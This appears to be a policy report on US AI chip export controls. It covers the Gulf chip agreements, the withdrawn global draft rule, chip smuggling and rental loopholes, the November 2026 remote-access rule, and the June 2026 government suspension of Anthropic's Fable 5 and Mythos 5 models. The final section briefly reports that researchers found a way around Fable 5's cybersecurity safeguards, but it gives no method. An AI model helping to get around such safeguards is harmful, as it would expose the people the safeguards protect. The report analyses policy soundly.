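The 2025 approvals can be compared with the limit for validated end users as well as the country cap, since G42 and Humain might have qualified for that status. It would have allowed each company 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, and the approvals exceeded that limit by only about a third. The Qatari agreement departs further from the old rule, because QAI, Qatar's national AI company, could receive more than the rule would have allowed any company with that status even in 2027.

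The licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip company, reportedly also required the Emirates and Saudi Arabia each to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar they spent on it at home. The Commerce Department's announcement mentions security and reporting but not investment. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* overstates the burden when it says that a condition like this would in effect double a buyer's costs, because the buyer would own the American investment and might profit from it. But the buyer would have to raise twice the capital, which a Gulf state fund can do far more easily than a start-up in Kenya or Vietnam.

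In July 2026 BIS dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved recipients in the Emirates. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including state-owned companies and government contractors. A company applies to BIS to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and make a decision.

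The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. The condition is striking because it concerns which country the company belongs to, as well as what it does with its chips and its Chinese partners.

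The rule moved the Emirates into a favoured group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld notes that the Emirates are the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. BIS gave several reasons for the move, including the Emirates' export controls, their role in the American-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and their investments in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. With so many reasons, it is hard to say how much the security promises mattered.

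The rule also changed how the United States can enforce those promises. Officials can attach conditions to a licence and refuse further licences to a company that breaks them, but G42 no longer needs further licences, at least until April. BIS can still take G42 off the list, and separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. But a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about such companies, whose licences had been contentious partly because they might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the investment company MGX had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. BIS also said it intended to review MGX's licence applications favourably.

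The Qatari agreement is closer to the original Gulf model. The Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips, two-thirds of them for data centres that American companies operate, and BIS is to monitor the security terms. The department has disclosed which subjects those terms cover but not the standards they set, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

Deliveries have started, but the companies have mostly announced megawatts and plans rather than chips received. In August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that a system with AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers from Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In October, Humain and Nvidia planned to add about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts, with the first phase starting before the end of the year. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia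 deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) adds that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. In Abu Dhabi, G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to be running by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the planned campus.

### The draft global rule of February 2026

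In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered making something like the Gulf terms general. It sent a 129-page draft rule to the White House budget office in late February, the sixth version that BIS had written, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. Exporters would have needed American approval for AI chips going anywhere in the world, and the conditions would have depended on the size of the buyer's project:

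| Size of project | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Faster approval with few conditions |
| Medium-sized clusters | Clearance before applying for a licence, disclosure of the business and its use of the chips, and on-site inspections by American officials |
| 200,000 GB300s or more for one organisation in one country | Negotiations with the US government, security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

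The draft was more generous than the Diffusion Rule to small buyers but stricter with large projects by companies from allied countries. A small buyer could have bought 1,000 GB300s on easy terms, compared with 448 under the old small-order limit. The draft also seems to have had no fixed national cap. The Diffusion Rule almost entirely exempted companies from eighteen allied countries, but under the draft a large German or Japanese project would have needed clearance and inspections. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s and would have faced American scrutiny of its European sites.

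Saif Khan, a former national security official under President Biden, agreed that the draft could help prevent leaks, but objected that the worldwide requirement was too broad. He also worried that the administration meant to use it as leverage over allies. That worry is fair, particularly about the investment condition, because even an ally with good security would have had to invest in the United States.

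The White House objected for a different reason. An official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls or his policy of encouraging AI exports. Another official played it down as a very early set of ideas, while someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0". Nvidia's shares fell by 1.7% and AMD's by 2% when the news came out. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that an update to the budget office's website on Friday 13 March showed the Commerce Department had withdrawn the draft, without explanation.

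Despite the withdrawal, the administration had not given up on conditions. The Commerce Department had said a week earlier that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Middle East agreements, and the agreement with Qatar followed in November. Axios reported that Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how much access each one gets. A general rule would make that harder, because once the government publishes the conditions for 200,000 chips, every buyer knows what it must promise and the president has less left to bargain with.

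### Declarations and programmes that sound like access

Four other American initiatives since 2025 speak of sharing AI technology with partners. None of them guarantees anyone a chip.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, and signing does not make a country one. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", but do not name China or specify any controls. The declaration sets no deadlines, quantities or penalties, so it would be hard to accuse any signatory, including the United States, of breaking its word, even if it did nothing.

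Pax Silica may appeal to governments partly because it commits them to little. It grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, and its members by June 2026 included Argentina, India, Kazakhstan and the EU, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* adds that it also appeals because it doesn't rank countries, whereas India, Singapore and the Emirates had resented the idea that they should stay a generation behind the frontier under the Diffusion Rule. Signatories get a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, but this doesn't include permission to buy them, as Singapore found when BIS listed it as a diversion risk in November 2026.

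In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean is sympathetic to the initiative but finds few tangible results after its June summit. These included a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama, which could eventually help officials track chips. He warns that the initiative will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another declaration, this one on protecting sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. The signatories included Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). Qatar got its chip agreement about a week later. The timing suggests a link, but Qatar may well have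 got its chips without signing, since it and the United States had already announced a wider economic partnership in May 2025.

The AI Opportunity Statement is about expanding access to AI and encouraging its use. Its commitment to growth over strict regulation may constrain governments that want to regulate American AI companies, but the statement has no evident means of enforcement. It includes no commitments to prevent chip diversion or secure data centres, so it gives the United States little reason to trust a country with more chips.

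Through the American AI Exports Program, the US government makes promises to American companies more than to foreign governments. Trump created the program by executive order in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and technical help. The packages must still comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, so a government-backed package for a buyer in Saudi Arabia could still need a licence for its chips.

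The Commerce Department invited proposals on 16 March 2026, three days after it withdrew the draft rule. Companies could either form a standing group to offer a complete package or come together for a single opportunity. In Fudan University's view, this could simplify buying, since a country would deal with one approved group instead of many vendors. However, foreign companies appear ineligible to join, according to the Atlantic Council. That weakens the offer for a country that wants its own AI industry and not just American products.

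The EU and the United States came closest to an explicit exchange in their joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres, which would buy about 1.6 million H100s at the price CSIS gives. The EU also planned to work with the United States on technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States", to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place".

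Under that wording, the United States tries to help only after the EU has adopted the requirements. Neither step is a legal obligation, and the EU could not order its companies to buy the chips. But the statement ties a specific security measure to a specific benefit, which the Pax Silica Declaration does not.

### How the Cold War export committee rewarded outsiders

Governments have made firmer bargains over sensitive technology before. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Members decided unanimously what to restrict, and each enforced the restrictions itself.

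Neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden were outside the committee, and American officials worried that Western technology would reach Moscow through them. In the 1980s Congress offered such countries a bargain in section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act. If a country agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to COCOM's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to it like exports to members. Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Sweden were among those that gained better treatment this way.

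This was a better offer than Pax Silica in two respects. The country knew roughly what it had to do, because COCOM's controls were the standard. And once the two governments had an agreement, the United States was legally required to provide the reward, although American officials still decided whether the country's restrictions were comparable. The July 2026 rule for the Emirates is partly similar, because BIS gave a country outside the multilateral regimes much the same status as countries inside them. But the Emirates negotiated this status for themselves, and Saudi Arabia can't tell from the rule how to get the same.

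COCOM also shows that matching export laws don't guarantee compliance. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and control systems for making quieter submarine propellers. Both countries were full members, but the companies used false paperwork to export the equipment. The American government found out only years later. False paperwork would also work for AI chips, and a government that relied only on its partners' laws would be just as slow to find out.

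### The nuclear bargain and "Chips for Peace"

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, all parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

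Even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not guarantee access to any particular technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became much more reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. India had made the plutonium for the device in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both peacefully. It had never joined the treaty, and no inspectors were checking whether it kept that promise.

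Inspections have not always stopped countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under safeguards. Inspectors at the time concentrated on the sites a country had declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

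The Emirates also have a nuclear bargain with the United States, which is more precise than their AI one. In 2009 they gave up enrichment and reprocessing on their own territory in a binding agreement that opened the way to American nuclear technology. IAEA inspectors, who do not work for the supplier, check their facilities. The agreement also lets the Emirates ask to renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have had an obvious use for a similar clause on chips in November 2026, when Qatar got permission for 300,000.

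*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, proposes applying the nuclear model to AI. Its name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Member states would regulate the development of the most advanced AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. To encourage countries to join, they would reserve access to chips for members. They would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that countries outside the agreement could not undercut it.

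The Gulf agreements require G42 and Humain to protect their chips, but O'Keefe would also have governments regulate what developers do with them. Unlike in those agreements, the United States would have to accept safety rules for its own companies. The nuclear powers never accepted comparable limits on their own arsenals under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other parties have resented that ever since.

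AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and measure its radiation, and a bomb needs a minimum quantity of it. A chip leaves no such trace of its use. The same cluster can train a medical model one week and a model for cyberattacks the next, and to tell the difference an inspector would need to see work that companies and governments keep secret. Mauricio Baker nevertheless concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, but only if governments prepared for it, in particular by developing secure ways to check hardware without exposing private information.

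Chips also lose value as leverage when a given AI ability takes less computing power, or when another country starts to export good chips. Enriched uranium has been a more stable bottleneck because a bomb still needs roughly as much of it as it did decades ago.

Chip agreements also differ from nuclear ones in who enforces them. The IAEA reports to a board of many governments, so a country under suspicion can argue its case before someone other than its supplier. With chips, the United States currently sells the technology, judges whether the buyer has complied and decides the penalty. O'Keefe's coalition would share this power among more countries, but most of them would be American allies. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because, despite their rivalry, neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. China would have no such reason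 to support an agreement whose members control the best chips and can keep them from China, and it would have a strong incentive to sell its own chips to countries that stayed out.

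## How technology passes through trusted countries, and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can get restricted American computing power through third countries by smuggling chips into China, buying them through a foreign subsidiary, or renting chips that stay abroad. American rules already prohibited smuggling and unlicensed purchases by subsidiaries, but renting was generally legal until November 2026.

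### Smuggled chips

Smugglers typically use a company in a country that can import advanced chips. The company orders servers, declares that it will use them itself, and passes them on. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four American federal cases since 2025.

Some orders look implausible in hindsight. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling in the same case.

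Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates are rough. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from another Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The research group Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total smuggled through 2025 and got a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Epoch AI also says that tighter controls increased the incentive to smuggle.

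C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, instead traced individual shipments and found 50 that had been diverted. The routes included purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. The count is a minimum because the method finds only shipments that leave a trail.

The most widely quoted figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2026 Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure is based on the firm's commercial database of chip production and destinations, and excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules.

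A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, which would make the total about 1.1 million chips. If the chips were GB300s, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, the total would be 750,000, with as much 8-bit computing power as 1.9 million H100s. The lower end of that range fits within Epoch AI's estimate, and SemiAnalysis's count covers nearly another year of smuggling.

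In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented some of SemiAnalysis's evidence. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear as Taiwanese exports to China only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

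SemiAnalysis values this suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 27,500 servers. If each server has eight chips and draws about 15 kilowatts, together they would contain 220,000 chips and draw 0.4 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the headline figure. Outsiders can't check the data behind the rest. Licensed sales are too small to explain the gap, since Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China since December 2025.

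Nanos and colleagues also believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. If so, stricter rules for Southeast Asia will miss much of the trade.

### Foreign subsidiaries and the May 2026 guidance

A lawyer quoted in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* (2025) said Chinese companies could get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. The headquarters test, which treats a subsidiary like its parent, should have prevented this.

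The Diffusion Rule accidentally made this requirement less clear. BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023 as a separate control on certain buyers. In January 2025, it moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into the new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began asking whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

On 31 May 2026 BIS answered that it had not. Its non-enforcement policy applied only to buyers with no parent in the embargoed group or Macau. BIS let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", and reminded exporters how to report their own violations. The reminder suggests that BIS thought some chips had already gone to the wrong buyers.

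Under the guidance, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a single H100. The guidance did not cover renting, so the subsidiary could still rent ten thousand H100s without a licence.

Purchases through subsidiaries are the hardest of the three routes to measure. Customs records show an ordinary import by a Malaysian or Singaporean company, and if the Chinese parent then uses the chips over a network, a researcher may count them as rented.

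### Rented computing power

BIS had long advised companies that remote access was not an export, so Chinese companies could rent chips openly, including in the countries Washington trusted most. Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Japanese company Datasection had signed contracts worth over $1.2 billion to give Tencent access to B200s.

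ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made itself, or can use remotely. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's total, which would be about 1.3 million on ChinaTalk's figure. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips leaves roughly 650,000 rented. This calculation is crude, because Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from a tenth to over half of the total.

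Chinese companies could probably rent far more if the rules allowed it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent.

Renting leaves the supplier's government some control, because an operator can end a contract or cut off a customer. A chip that has reached Shenzhen is very hard to get back.

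### The Megaspeed inquiries

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, installed them in data centres across Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was based in China. Singapore and the United States are investigating the company, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

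Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. If the missing chips were H100s, they would have filled the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for one country.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. It told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

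The smuggling remains an allegation. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, and Megaspeed categorically denies it. Two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these, if any, were Megaspeed's.

There is also some doubt about whether Megaspeed was really a Singaporean company. When New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. If its real head office was in China, Megaspeed needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought, even if none left Malaysia. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, but the headquarters test depends on where a company's head office and parent are, not on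 who its lenders are.

Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave it little help with investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It has two main licence requirements, one based on the country and the other on a data centre's customers.

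Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores the licence requirements for countries that BIS considered risky before the Diffusion Rule. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft can therefore receive servers in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers.

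The data-centre control applies worldwide. It requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. American cloud companies are not exempt. The control also continues after delivery, so an operator that later takes on enough Chinese customers to exceed the limit must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in the original sale.

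BIS will judge these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on shipping the best chips to China. For those shipments, the January 2026 change gave case-by-case review only to chips up to roughly the H200's level. BIS could therefore let a Chinese company rent B200s in Japan, though it would almost certainly refuse to let the same chips into China.

The threshold is equal to the following numbers of chips:

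| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a data centre can rent at most two full racks to Chinese customers without a licence.

This is too little to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 required, and over ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26. They would still be useful for adapting existing models or running them for customers.

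Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between "linked data centers", because BIS adds up their computing power. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company could still rent up to the limit at each of several unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each request needs only a few chips.

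The rule is less clear about how the limit applies to several customers at one site. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to that for "an entity", which might mean that each customer has its own limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use their comments to BIS to raise the issue of how computing power is added up.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. But a chip used to recommend videos can also run other models, so an operator relying on this exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

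The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there involves no export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Companies have several deadlines:

- Some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.
- Public comments close on 19 January 2027.
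- Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Operators must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, by the last deadline, so they could miss it if BIS is slow. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals. Operators that relied on BIS's old advice may therefore have to defend what they did before November.

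Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. In a separate part of the rule, BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is based in a country subject to licence requirements. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the controls by designing its own chip and having it made abroad.

The Commerce Department also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system.

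The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to enforce, according to a BIS press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen that happen before.

### What each check can detect

Buyers who apply for a licence must explain where the chips are going before they are shipped. Officials can then check whether the site exists and has enough electricity. The Bangkok order would probably have failed that check, but exports to Thailand needed no licence at the time, so no official had to review it. But licensing also makes every honest buyer wait, and licence officers still depend largely on what applicants tell them.

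Customer screening is the main check on renting, because the chips never move. Garekar expects all data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect owners. An audit can find a Chinese parent in a company register, but it may miss an owner who uses someone else's name, a lender with hidden influence, or a customer that sublets its capacity.

Inspectors can check for missing chips without seeing every one, by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If 5% are missing, checking 59 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. If 37% are missing, as in the first Megaspeed audit, seven checks are enough. Getting inspectors into data centres in several countries, preferably without warning, is the costly part. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives evidence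 that companies can deceive inspectors who announce their visits.

Location verification shows the maximum distance between a chip and a server in a known place by timing the chip's reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The chip needs a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

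Once the software exists, each of these checks costs almost nothing. But a chip that does not respond might be in China, or it might just be switched off or disconnected from the internet.

### Enforcement and early effects

BIS is a small agency for this workload. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025, and early that year it had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It now has to process licences for five more countries, review rental contracts and read the reports on shipments to American companies. The threats against governments that tolerate evasion may be partly meant to make those governments do some of the checking.

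Companies reacted before BIS had much time to enforce the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. These reports are second-hand and cover less than three weeks, so some of the business may resume once companies understand the rule and BIS starts issuing licences.

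Congress may go further than the new rule, which John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law, but it had not become law by early December. Patel and colleagues expected this bill or something similar to move forward. The bill could also cover rented chips inside the United States, which the rule does not, and a later administration could not drop a law as easily as BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule.

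The Chip Security Act was also still pending in November, so chipmakers had no general legal duty to build in location verification.

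## Access to the strongest AI models: the 2026 suspension and the trusted-partner list

A government can withdraw access to a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) much more easily than it can recover chips it has sold, which it must find and persuade someone to return. Customers use the model over a network while the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. The government therefore has to deal only with the developer, which can cut off every customer within hours and restore access almost as quickly.

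Customers bear most of the harm when access to a model is suspended. A bank that has built its software around the model loses it the same day, whereas a country's data centres would keep running on the chips they had if the United States stopped licensing new ones.

Deciding whom to cut off is also harder for models than for chips. A chip goes to an address, but a model's user may be an account at a company with staff of thirty nationalities, or an automated program. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a ban on foreign users could also cover internal tools that send requests to a model automatically, including tools that switch to the newest model by default. For example, a Brazilian engineer in Texas could break such a ban by using a code editor without knowing which model it relied on.

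### Project Glasswing

At first, developers chose their own trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use a restricted model before the public or instead of it. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, but not the public, so that they could defend their own systems and widely used software. The named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

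The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to an anonymous official and gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

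On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, twice as many as officials had reportedly opposed adding. It said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say whether officials had dropped their objection. The new partners were in more than 15 countries, including India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

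Anthropic explained roughly how it chose the partners. Each had to meet its security requirements, and each maintained code that would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test depends on what an organisation protects, so a power company in Seoul can pass it as easily as one in Ohio.

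### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of the Glasswing expansion. He had earlier delayed a broader order on voluntary reporting because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary process for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The developer and the government "collaborate" to select those partners.

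The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need access, and does not mention allied governments or foreign companies.

Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers did not join.

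### The suspension of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

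Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, so the government's reasons have to be inferred from officials' later statements and press reports. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had told senior officials the day before that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after he refused. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group with links to China had used the same weakness. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic told the outlet that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

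Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

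The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Amodei may well have heard officials' concerns over the phone and found them unconvincing, which would have looked like a refusal to the officials. On the technical question, the public evidence better supports Anthropic's case. Anthropic later named several weaker models, including a Chinese one, that had found the same flaws in its tests, and other researchers can check this claim. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the suspension.

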